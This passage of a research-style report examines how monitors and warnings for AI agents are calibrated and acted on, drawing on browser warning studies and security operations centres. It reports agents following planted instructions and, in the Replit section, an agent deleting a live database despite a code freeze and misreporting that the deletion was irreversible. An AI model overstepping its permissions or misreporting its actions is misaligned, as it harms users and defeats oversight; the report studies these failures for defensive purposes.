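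A monitor can still rank cases well after a change that makes its threshold useless. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) moved probes between 20 subject areas and found that AUROC was nearly as high in the new area as in the original one. A threshold set for 5% false alarms in the original area gave a median of 7% in the new one, but in one in twenty transfers the rate was 26% or higher. An operator who checked only the AUROC after such a move would miss the increase in false alarms.

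In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result. Their alarm predicts when an agent operating a desktop computer will fail, using signals from outside the model, such as screen changes and signs of confusion in the agent's written reasoning. They used whole successful runs to set a 10% limit on false alarms. The alarm flagged 6.6% of successful runs and caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end. But the false alarm rate tripled when they switched to a stronger model for planning the agent's work. They recommend setting the threshold again for each new configuration.

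*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher detection rates, from 56% to 93% of failed runs on four benchmarks at a nominal 10% limit. Both systems predict ordinary task failures, which tend to leave more visible traces than a single harmful command.

Updates to the monitored model are another reason to repeat the test. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) kept probes fixed while changing the model. AUROC fell by a large amount in about 2% of tests after the model's numbers were compressed to save memory, and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning (further training on new examples). In a follow-up test, a simple realignment that needed no new labels repaired every affected probe. Duan judged these repairs by AUROC, so an operator would still have to check the threshold.

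### Limits of the audit and the cost of acting

Gao's most striking result, zero detections in 38 harmful cases, comes from a small sample and is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Gao labels the AgentDojo test as having insufficient support because the plan required 40 harmful cases. Testing with ten attempts per case suits a system that retries tasks, but an agent that tries once has fewer chances to trigger a false alarm. When Gao counted only the first attempt and set new thresholds, the monitor with the probe had a false alarm rate of 11.8% at the 10% limit instead of 20.0%. The four settings are case studies, so they can't show how often probes fail in general.

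The audit also didn't measure what happens when a system acts on an alarm. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) did, using a model that predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When the model predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's context, as auto mode's input probe does. On a set of difficult questions, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to about 38% with undoing and to between 35% and 37% with warnings. Another agent was barely affected. The expected-cost calculation in the previous section counted a warning as half a minute of reading time, which would be far too low if a false warning can make an agent fail.

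Vasudev and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when to intervene. Intervening helps only if the share of runs that would otherwise fail is above d / (r + d), where r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it ruins. In a pilot with 50 household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the break-even point was 82%. The agent failed 89% of the tasks without help, and intervention did raise its success rate slightly in the full test.

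For one robot monitor in *RESCUE* (2026), the break-even false alarm rate was 1.01%, and acting on alarms was worthwhile only below that rate. The monitor caught 88% of failures, but its false alarm rate was 7.25%.

An alarm can help or do harm depending on the response to it. When Kumar and colleagues stopped every run that triggered an alarm, at a threshold with 10% false alarms, the share of tasks completed fell from 80.3% to 72.3%. In a separate experiment, they used alarms to call in a stronger model, which could correct the agent or make it plan again. When they reran 70 tasks that the agent had failed using this method, 23 succeeded.

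### Several thresholds, or none

A system that warns, escalates and blocks at different scores needs evidence for each threshold. Suppose the operator will accept false warnings in 10% of harmless runs, false escalations in 5% and false blocks in 1%. To have 95% confidence in each limit separately, the operator needs at least 29, 59 and 299 independent harmless runs, respectively. The same runs can count towards all three. For 95% confidence that all three limits hold together, the operator can divide the 5% risk of error equally between them, which raises the minimums to 39, 80 and 408.

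An operator with 100 harmless runs could therefore justify the thresholds for warning and escalating, but not the one for blocking. The expected-cost bands would also require harmful examples.

Raghav suggests sending a call to a reviewer when it passes a low per-call threshold, and halting the agent when the run passes a high per-run threshold. The per-run threshold is difficult to set. When Raghav chose it using the probe's training runs, it flagged 29% of new harmless runs instead of the intended 5%. The reviewer also needs information that the probe lacks. When a text check on the same input had to agree with the probe before the agent was halted, the two together caught nine of 38 leaking runs, compared with ten for the probe alone.

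When there is too little evidence to set a threshold, the system should report that it has no threshold. The 23 harmless cases from ST-WebAgentBench could support a false-alarm limit of about 12%, which might be acceptable for notices to a monitoring team that expects many false alarms, but they couldn't support a 5% limit for blocks. A monitor without a threshold raises no alarms, so if the operator's dashboard showed this as "0% false alarms", the monitor with the least evidence would appear the most precise.

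The operator must also decide what happens to actions while a detector has no threshold, because letting them all run would treat missing evidence as evidence of safety. Gao recommends escalation and least privilege (giving the agent only the access its task requires). In the branch example, withholding permission to delete remote branches would have prevented the deletion, whatever the detectors reported.

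## Who reads a warning: browser users and AI agents

The value of a warning depends on what its recipient does next. The expected-cost calculation was based on the assumption that a warning prevents half the harm. Browser makers have measured something close to that share among millions of users. There is much less evidence about AI agents, and most of it concerns instructions or feedback rather than warnings.

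### Browser warnings in 2013

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded what people did after 25.4 million security warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox. The data came from users who had agreed to share statistics and were browsing as usual. Laboratory studies had suggested that most people ignore such warnings, but in one of them 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

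Each warning filled the page and stopped the site from loading until the user left or clicked through. This is a kind of escalation, except that the person who decides is the same one who wanted to visit the site.

Malware and phishing warnings relied on a Google list of dangerous sites, and very few were false alarms. Certificate warnings appeared when the browser couldn't confirm that it had a private connection to the right site. An attacker intercepting the connection can cause this error, but so can a badly configured server, and the browser usually can't determine which is responsible.

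| Share of warnings that users clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The Firefox certificate figure is the least certain because it is based on 10,976 warnings shown to users of pre-release versions. The researchers couldn't separate attacks from false alarms, and some users who clicked through had probably judged the situation correctly.

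Chrome users ignored certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, which seemed to be partly because the browsers treated sensitive sites and repeat visits differently. Chrome didn't let users bypass certificate errors on some sensitive sites, such as PayPal, so the warnings they could bypass tended to concern less important sites. This could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the two rates. Firefox also saved a user's exception permanently by default, while Chrome kept showing the warning. If someone left one site after a warning but visited another nine times despite it, the same behavior would produce a click-through rate of 90% in Chrome and 50% in Firefox. Firefox also required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that this explained much, since about 85% of the Firefox users who reached the last step completed it.

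Users also showed signs of fatigue. The most common certificate error made up 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and users clicked through it faster and more often than they did for expired certificates (81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4%). This is only a correlation, and an expired certificate may be more surprising on a site that worked last week. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

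Expertise didn't reliably make people more likely to heed warnings. People who used Chrome's experimental daily version, which is meant for developers and enthusiasts, clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, although their rate for phishing warnings was close to everyone else's. Coding agents have a similar group of users.

### Wording and the default choice

Google then tested which features of a warning affect users' behavior. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues) reports an experiment that showed randomly chosen Chrome users different certificate warnings over ten days in August 2013. A copy of Firefox's warning cut click-throughs from 67.9% to 56.1%, so the warning's appearance explained about a third of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates. Adding a picture of a policeman to Chrome's own warning made no useful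 difference, and a picture of a criminal lowered the rate by about one percentage point. A simple second click deterred few people, since 98% of those who made the first click also made the second.

A larger redesign followed in 2014. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues replaced Chrome's technical text with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. The old warning had given both choices equal prominence, but the new one had a bright blue button that took the user back to safety, and it hid the link to continue until the user clicked "Advanced".

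| Text | Layout | Warnings heeded |
|---|---|---:|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

New wording alone had almost no effect on compliance, while the new default choice nearly doubled it. No group saw the old text in the new layout, so the plainer words may have helped once the layout was in place. After Google released the grey version, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later.

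The redesign didn't make people understand the threat. In a separate survey with two possible answers, 49.2% of those who read the new text correctly identified what an attacker might do, compared with 37.7% for the old text. Even the higher figure is no better than guessing. A layout that steers people without informing them will also turn them away from harmless sites. Since certificate errors are mostly false alarms, some of the extra people who heeded the redesigned warning must have been avoiding harmless sites.

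Even so, the effect is large enough to change which response a system should choose. Suppose people heed warnings about real attacks as often as other warnings, so that the share of harm prevented rises from 37% to 62%. With the other numbers from the expected-cost example unchanged, the range of attack probabilities where warning has the lowest expected cost widens from 0.14–0.28% to 0.08–0.54%. Cases in which only one of the two detectors fired, at 0.37% and 0.42%, would move from escalation to warning, so redesigning the warning page would leave the reviewer with no escalated cases.

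### Repeated warnings and false alarms

In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt tested six policies for when a browser should repeat a warning to users who override it and later return to the site. The test covered 1.6 million Chrome certificate warnings. They also measured how often users who had once overridden a warning turned back when they saw it again, a rate they called regret.

| How long Chrome remembered an override | Warnings heeded | Regret |
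|---|---:|---:|
| Until the browser closed | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

Google adopted the one-week policy in 2015. Among all users who shared statistics, compliance was then 72% and regret 18%.

Compliance could rise without anyone taking warnings more seriously, because a longer memory removes warnings that people would have overridden again. If 25 of every 100 warnings under the original policy were such repeats, removing them would raise compliance from 56% to 75%, which would account for the whole effect. Weinberger and Felt hoped that fewer unnecessary warnings would make people trust the remaining ones more over time, but this experiment can't show whether that happened.

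A brain-imaging study they cite gives better evidence for the psychological effect. People processed a security message less after seeing it once and much less after thirteen exposures. But fatigue doesn't fully explain how users respond to warnings. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had just received. Users' reasons for complying or not depended on the context, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated.

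In 2024, Google split Chrome's download warnings into a weaker "suspicious" warning and a stronger "dangerous" one, depending on how certain its malware detector was. Google reported that users bypassed fewer warnings and heeded them faster, but gave no figures. For users with enhanced protection, Chrome also began running a deeper scan on most suspicious files automatically, instead of asking users for a decision that few were in a position to make.

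In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission by default before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site. Previously it showed only a "Not Secure" label. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain that people can overlook the label, which never appears on pages that redirect immediately and otherwise appears only after the data is exposed. Interruptive warnings also worked better in an older laboratory study described by Akhawe and Felt. Attackers fooled 90% of participants who saw Internet Explorer's passive phishing warning, 45% of those who saw its interruptive one, and nobody who saw Firefox's.

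Warnings interrupt people, so Google ran a trial before the launch to measure how often users would see them. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Chrome keeps the number down by exempting private networks and not repeating the warning for sites the user visits regularly.

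### Corrective feedback in GuardianAgentBench

An AI agent needs to change its plan in response to a warning, but it doesn't need visual cues such as a blue button. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback that tells an agent what is wrong with its next step. The benchmark has 580 scenarios involving office work such as email, calendars and customer service. In 182 of them, the researchers altered the tool results, for instance by removing data or planting instructions.

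Before each tool call runs, three guards examine it and the conversation so far. One checks whether the arguments are valid, another whether the agent has skipped a necessary tool, and the third whether the call is redundant or irrelevant. All three use Claude Sonnet 4.5. If no guard finds a problem, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent receives their combined feedback, such as a note that a user ID is missing, and can try again. After two unsuccessful retries, the system blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback.

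The agent gets feedback, as with MAS-Guard's reflection response, but the flagged call never runs as proposed, so this is a block with an explanation. Naik and colleagues measured how the guards changed the results of Claude Opus 4.5:

| Result without guards | Scenarios | Changed with guards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failed | 151 | 30 succeeded (19.9%) |
| Succeeded | 429 | 2 failed (0.5%) |

The guards probably caused most of the 30 recoveries. Agents don't behave identically every time, so some failures would have turned into successes on a second attempt anyway. But if chance were the main cause, about as many scenarios should have changed from success to failure, and only two did. With a sample this small, the true recovery rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 27%.

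That rate doesn't measure how often the agent followed the feedback it received. In the other 121 failures, the guards may have detected nothing, or the agent may have ignored good feedback or followed bad feedback. The totals don't distinguish these possibilities, which need different fixes. The results also don't show how many cases ended with an alert to a person.

Besides the two spoiled scenarios, another drawback is the extra model calls. Each attempt at a step requires three, so a step that uses both retries requires nine, plus the agent's own revisions. The main results don't include the added time or computation.

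Feedback about safety may help agents less than these results suggest. The guards mostly correct errors in using tools, and an agent that learns a user ID is missing can look it up. A warning that a document may contain planted instructions gives the agent nothing similar to fix. Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and graded the results, which may favor guards built on the same model, though its grades matched human judgement in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

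Naik and colleagues also tried putting general safety instructions in the agent's system prompt, the standing text that precedes a task. This raised Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points and lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's by 0.3, but raised DeepSeek-V3.2's by 5.5. The guards raised every model's score, by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Specific feedback at the moment of action worked better than general advice at the start, much as browser warnings that interrupt users work better than labels.

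### Reminders in an agent's context

Few researchers have tested adding a warning and letting the agent continue, as auto mode's input probe does. The closest test is in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026). The researchers collected 111 runs in which one of three Qwen models had carried out a planted instruction. They reconstructed each run up to the moment before the harmful action, intervened, and let the model choose again. One intervention was a written reminder, which the researchers call a strong, simple baseline.

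To check for side effects, they added the reminder to 32 harmless contexts. The agent still made a tool call every time, and in 94% of cases it called the intended function. The warnings tested by Vasudev and colleagues, by contrast, sharply reduced one agent's success on difficult questions, but the two tests measured different things. A reminder can leave the next tool call intact and still disrupt the work over the following twenty steps.

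In the same study, the researchers also appended a learned sequence to the context, meant to push the model's internal state away from obeying planted text. It redirected the agent in up to a third of cases, but it worked just as well in layers where the targeted signal barely existed. They concluded that the extra material itself had disturbed the model. Some of a written warning's apparent success could come from the same effect.

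General reminders have had mixed results elsewhere. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), prompts with explicit safety warnings reduced successful attacks on most models compared with prompts that encouraged trust, but the reduction varied by model and type of risk. Claude models improved little because few attacks on them had succeeded already. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) explicitly told agents to quit when they lacked confidence. Safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Unlike many warnings, that instruction gave the agents a definite alternative to continuing.

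An agent that obeys every warning would have a different weakness, because attackers can write false ones. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents accept good advice and reject malicious advice while they browse dangerous websites, avoid shopping scams and repair unsafe code. A model's task performance poorly predicted how well it judged the advice. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will handle warnings better, and have to test this separately.

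### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025) noted that a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes, was also in force. Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of the project, according to Tom's Hardware.

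These instructions came from a user, and the published accounts don't describe a detector that flagged the deletion, so the incident can't show how often agents ignore detector warnings. It does show that a clear and relevant prohibition in an agent's context may fail to stop a destructive action. If the freeze had also removed the agent's permission to write to the live database, preventing the deletion would not have depended on the agent's compliance.

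Lemkin seems to have believed the agent when it said the deletion couldn't be undone. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature covering database changes, and an account reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says that Replit recovered the data. So the agent was an unreliable source about the consequences of its own action.

### What to log

Browser makers can measure a warning's effect by counting the users who turn back, because users have already asked for the page and nearly all would continue without a warning. An AI agent warned about suspicious text might have ignored the text anyway. If agents behaved well after 95% of logged warnings, the warnings may have had a large effect or none.

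For each warning, a designer should log which detector raised it, the score and threshold, the exact wording, and who received it. The log should also show what the recipient was about to do, if known, and what happened next. An agent may drop the action, change it, carry it out unaltered or reach the same result by another route. Only dropping or changing the action can count as heeding the warning. The designer should take the outcome from the affected system, because an agent can misreport it, as the Replit agent did when it described the damage. People should later check a sample of cases, including those in which the recipient complied, to see which warnings were justified.

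Repeated warnings need their own label so that the designer can calculate compliance both per warning and per distinct decision, and avoid mistaking a shorter list of warnings for a change in behavior.

None of these records shows what would have happened without the warning. Withholding warnings from people is hard to justify, and every group in Chrome's experiments received one. Agents are easier to study because a designer can save the context just before a warning and replay it in an isolated copy. The designer should run each case with the warning, without it, and with an irrelevant notice of the same length, to measure how much of the effect comes from adding any text at all.

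Suppose the replays gave these results, which are invented:

| Version | Harmful actions in 100 attacks | Completed tasks in 100 harmless cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| No notice | 40 | 90 |
| Irrelevant notice | 34 | 88 |
| Warning | 10 | 81 |

The warning prevents 30 of 40 harmful actions, although any added text would have prevented six of those. It also makes nine in every hundred harmless tasks fail. If only 1.8% of alarms are real, as in the first base-rate example, 1,000 warnings would prevent about five harmful actions and make about 88 harmless tasks fail. In that case, the designer should keep the warning only if one harmful action is worse than about 16 failed tasks.

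## Security operations centres: what happens when most alerts are false

Warnings can also go to a monitoring team. In computer security, such teams work in security operations centres (SOCs), where analysts watch an organisation's systems and investigate alerts. Most alerts are false or unimportant, and there are usually far more than the analysts can examine.

### The path of an alert

A detection rule triggers an alert when activity matches it, for example when a computer contacts hundreds of others within a few seconds. The alert goes to a central system that collects alerts and logs from many tools and can combine related alerts. A first-line analyst then either closes the alert, in which case it may never be reviewed again, or passes it to a senior analyst, who investigates further and may declare an incident.

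| Stage | How an attack can get lost |
|---|---|
| Detection rule | No rule covers the attack, or an exclusion stops the rule from firing |
| Central system | The alert disappears into a summary, or ranks too low for anyone to open |
| First-line analyst | The analyst closes the alert as harmless |
| Senior analyst | The analyst receives the alert but doesn't act |
| Customer | An outside company runs the SOC, and the customer ignores its report |

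*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how the US retailer Target lost customers' credit card data in 2013. A malware detector that Target had recently bought for $1.6 million raised an alarm. Target's security operations centre (SOC) in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

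According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most SOCs avoid automatic responses that could disrupt the business because they don't trust detectors that raise many false alarms. The same distrust may explain why nobody in Minneapolis acted. If so, false alarms both ruled out automatic blocking and made staff less likely to act on the alerts escalated to them instead.

### What "99% false positives" means

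The study's title comes from one analyst's estimate that 99% of the SOC's alarms were false positives. The researchers surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, mostly in the UK. Among the survey respondents who gave figures, one found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

The analysts interviewed use "false positive" for two different things. In a false alarm, the rule fires when the activity it was written to detect hasn't occurred. One SOC had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Those words are also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale triggered an alert for a database attack. In a benign trigger, the rule correctly detects the activity, but it is legitimate. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java fires constantly at companies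 that still use them. The analysts said most of their false positives were benign triggers.

Better detection can't remove benign triggers, because the detector already identifies the activity correctly. The analyst lacks information about the organisation. At one SOC, analysts investigated a large volume of unfamiliar traffic before they learned that someone had installed a new security tool on the network. Even the network team, who sat next to them, hadn't known what it was.

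Outsourced SOCs have more trouble with false alarms, since customers may withhold logs and network diagrams. Interviewees said that analysts at these SOCs tend to report anything suspicious, partly to avoid looking incompetent. Customers then have to sort through the false alarms themselves.

An agent's actions can also be benign triggers, such as when a rule flags the agent for deleting remote branches that the user wanted deleted.

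### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing centre

The 0.01% figure that Ndichu and colleagues cite for the share of alerts linked to true attacks comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts that the centre's SOC recorded between 2018 and 2022, along with reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002. They worked out causes for the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards.

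| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The first row covers only three attacks, which set off 1,101, 12 and 1 alerts, so the number of alerts is a poor guide to the number of attacks. About 2.6 million of the benign triggers reported failures in the logging system, and another 2.7 million came from outside firms that the centre worked with to test its defences.

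From 2020, the centre used a router that cut off addresses whose behavior matched high-confidence attack patterns. It handled 44.9% of alerts without human involvement. Roughly two fifths of those alerts were benign triggers, by the researchers' count. The centre could probably tolerate this because cutting off an outside address seldom disrupts its own work. Even with the router, about 13,800 alerts a day remained for a team of nine.

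In one attack, the automatic response came much sooner than the human one. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a database account with no password. Two minutes later, the server began scanning outside computers, which triggered the first alert. The router soon blocked the attacker's attempts to find other vulnerable machines inside the centre. But the alerts about the compromised server needed a person to review them, and an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off only at 07:11, nearly three and a half hours after the first alert. By then the server had generated 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine in a four-hour period.

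The delay fits a wider pattern. Although the SOC operates around the clock, it discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. More attacks began outside working hours, but Yang and colleagues found no evidence that attackers chose those times deliberately.

The network monitor detected seven of the 11 successful attacks in the years with alert data, so reducing false alarms would not have exposed every attack. Account owners reported two of the other four, and other people or tools found the remaining two. The monitor detected scanning and password guessing well, but it missed quieter activity, such as the theft of a few credentials. These results come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and they exclude alerts from software on individual machines.

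### Alert fatigue and unread alerts

Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the false alarm rate, and the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. The third is closest to the everyday meaning of fatigue and the hardest to measure. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which introduced a platform for experiments on analysts, noted that few experiments had measured their performance, although research on human operators shows that they do worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common. Interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues support the same conclusion but rely on analysts' own accounts.

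Many alerts go uninvestigated because teams lack time or staff, not only because analysts tire. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports on a survey of 250 IT and security professionals, who said their teams left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated for lack of time or staff. They put the average investigation at 75 minutes, and nearly three quarters of their organisations received more than 50 alerts a day. Investigating 50 alerts at that pace would take over 62 hours, or about eight working days for one analyst.

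Prophet Security, which commissioned the survey, sells AI tools for investigating alerts, and the answers are respondents' own estimates. Sixty percent of respondents also said they could recall an uninvestigated alert that later became a serious incident. A respondent could say yes on the basis of one such alert in several years, so the figure doesn't show what share of ignored alerts were dangerous.

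### Correct decisions with poor explanations

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how well 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe judge the alerts they examine. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools to judge six cases from their SOC's past alerts, and they wrote a reason for each decision.

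The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right, or 83%, but four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%. Of the 24 decisions about the two real threats, four were wrong and one was missing. The paper is also unclear about one of the false alarms, which it describes in a footnote as a true alarm because that machine should never have produced the traffic. If the footnote is right, the score falls to 75%.

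Only 22 decisions came with a valid explanation. The researchers accepted an explanation if it showed an understanding of the cause or would help another analyst, so repeating the name of the alert didn't count. In one case, a developer's ordinary work had triggered the alerts, and 11 analysts correctly dismissed them, but only one could explain why they were harmless. With more than five minutes per case, the analysts might have explained their decisions better. Many complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or in a database of the organisation's equipment.

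An analyst's explanation of why an alert was harmless matters because other people rely on it. One analyst wrote "action was prevented, it is OK", which gives a senior colleague nothing to check. The explanation also helps prevent the next false alarm, since an analyst who doesn't know why an alert was harmless can't easily write an exception that covers only harmless cases.

### Risk-based alerting: adding up weak signals

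Several weak alerts about one machine can be stronger evidence than any of them alone. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic are each fairly ordinary, but if they occur on the same computer in one day, malware may be stealing data. Risk-based alerting adds up the risk from alerts about the same machine or user, and alerts an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. The strictest-verdict rule, by contrast, gives no extra weight to a second detector that agrees with the first.

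Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, combines signals with a formula called noisy-OR. If r is the current risk and w is the weight of a new signal, then

new risk = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Canale's system has an alert threshold of 0.7. Signals with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 raise the risk from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.71, so together they produce an alert that none would have produced alone. The risk halves every six hours, and the system gives less weight to rules that fire often. The formula treats signals as independent, so an event that triggers two rules counts twice.

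Practitioners have used risk-based alerting since 2018, but mostly based on individual success stories. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) reduced the practice to five hypotheses about which alerts are most likely to be real. They measured the AUROC of each hypothesis on eight sets of labelled alerts.

| Hypothesis | An alert is riskier if | Mean AUROC |
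|---|---|---:|
| Rule level | The rule's author gave it a higher severity | 0.72 |
| Accumulation | Many alerts concern the same machine within a minute | 0.81 |
| Variety | Many different rules fire on the same machine within an hour | 0.87 |
| Rarity | Alerts of this type are uncommon that day | 0.48 |
| Aperiodicity | Alerts of this type don't follow a regular schedule | 0.57 |
| All five combined | The weighted average of the five scores is higher | 0.92 |

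For each data set, the researchers took the weights from the other seven, so they didn't get the combined result by fitting the weights to the test data. Variety received by far the most weight, 44% on average. This supports the idea that agreement between different detectors is more informative than repeated alerts from one of them.

Ranking alerts by the combined score can help analysts find many more of the real ones. In one data set, 51 of 1,819 alerts were real. An analyst with time to read only a tenth of the alerts would find 50 of the 51 using the combined score, but only about eight using severity. In another data set, with 44 real alerts among 9,186, the analyst would find 43 using the combined score and about 29 using severity. Even with the combined score, 95% of the alerts the analyst read in the second data set would be false.

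Rarity's poor average is partly due to the test data. In one data set, 98% of the alerts came from the attack, so attack alerts were common and the rarity score ranked them almost exactly backwards. Ranking by rarity scored 0.99 on the data set with the smallest share of real alerts, but only 0.40 on the one with the second smallest. At the supercomputing centre, all three attacks that Yang and colleagues could check had produced unusually rare combinations of alerts. But their measure added up a score for each type of alert on a machine, so a wider variety of alerts also raised the total.

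A more serious problem for anyone trying to stop an attack in progress is that the 0.92 depends on later alerts, because the system scores each alert using the period on both sides of it. Uetz and colleagues estimate the resulting delay at about half an hour for the one-hour window. When they used only earlier alerts, the mean AUROC fell to 0.75. They consider that drop manageable, but it leaves the system barely better than severity alone. Seven of the eight data sets also come from simulated users, and the eighth combines real activity at a company with a simulated attack.

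Canale's results also come from a simulation, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Canale measured how many attacks each system found when limited to ten false alarms a day. Adding up weak signals found 11 to 19 percentage points more attacks than individually tuned rules. When the system also passed some of the risk to connected users, machines and services, it found 81% of the attacks that left traces in several parts of the infrastructure, up from 62%. But with ten times as many machines and the same limit on false alarms, it found only half as many of the attacks.

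### Exclusions accumulate

The simplest remedy for a noisy rule is an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in a specified situation. One public rule flags programs that read the part of Windows memory that stores login credentials. In November 2021, a maintainer added the Windows program taskhostw.exe to the rule's exclusions because it was causing false alarms. The one-line change made sense at the time, but the rule includes no guidance on when to reconsider it.

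*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines how exclusions were added and removed over nine years of revisions to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and withdrew them in 304. The paper estimates that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later.

Their explanation is that analysts usually review a rule because it has fired, and an exclusion stops it from firing. Maintainers also don't seem to prioritise the exclusions that matter most, since exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only defence against a technique as on rules where other rules covered the same technique.

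The risk from an old exclusion depends on whether an attacker can meet its conditions, and the study doesn't show that any attack got through because of one. Of the exclusions based on file paths, 33% require write access to a protected folder, which an attacker would first have to obtain. But 64% would apply to any program with the right filename or in a folder that ordinary users can write to. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest starting a review with the 12% that are both easy to exploit and broad, such as those that exempt a whole folder.

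SigmaHQ's maintainers write rules for many organisations at once, so an individual SOC may manage its exclusions better or worse than they do. Disabling a rule is a step beyond exclusions, and two in five respondents to the Prophet Security survey said they had done it, or considered it, because they couldn't keep up with a rule's alerts.

### AI as the first-line analyst

AI could remove the shortage of attention by investigating every alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) compared five common ways of organising an AI agent for this task, all with the same underlying model, on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network under attack. The agents could search the company's logs before deciding whether to close or escalate each alert. The best missed 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

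The agents often treated a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. When their searches returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although a search can return nothing because the agent looked in the wrong place. Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

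Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that divides the work among three agents. One gathers evidence and proposes a decision, a second challenges the proposal without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and can trigger more searches. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, only about a dozen of them by mistake.

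The test was easier than it looks, though, because two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Uetz and colleagues ranked one set of alerts from the same simulated attack by severity alone and got an AUROC of 0.99. They argue that anyone proposing a language model for this work should first show that it beats simple scoring.

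The false alarm rate would also matter more in a real SOC. A dozen mistakes among 1,022 harmless alerts is a rate of about 1.2%. At that rate, the 13,800 alerts that reached people each day at the supercomputing centre would lead to about 160 false escalations a day. If only 0.01% of alerts were genuine, fewer than one in 100 escalations would be genuine.

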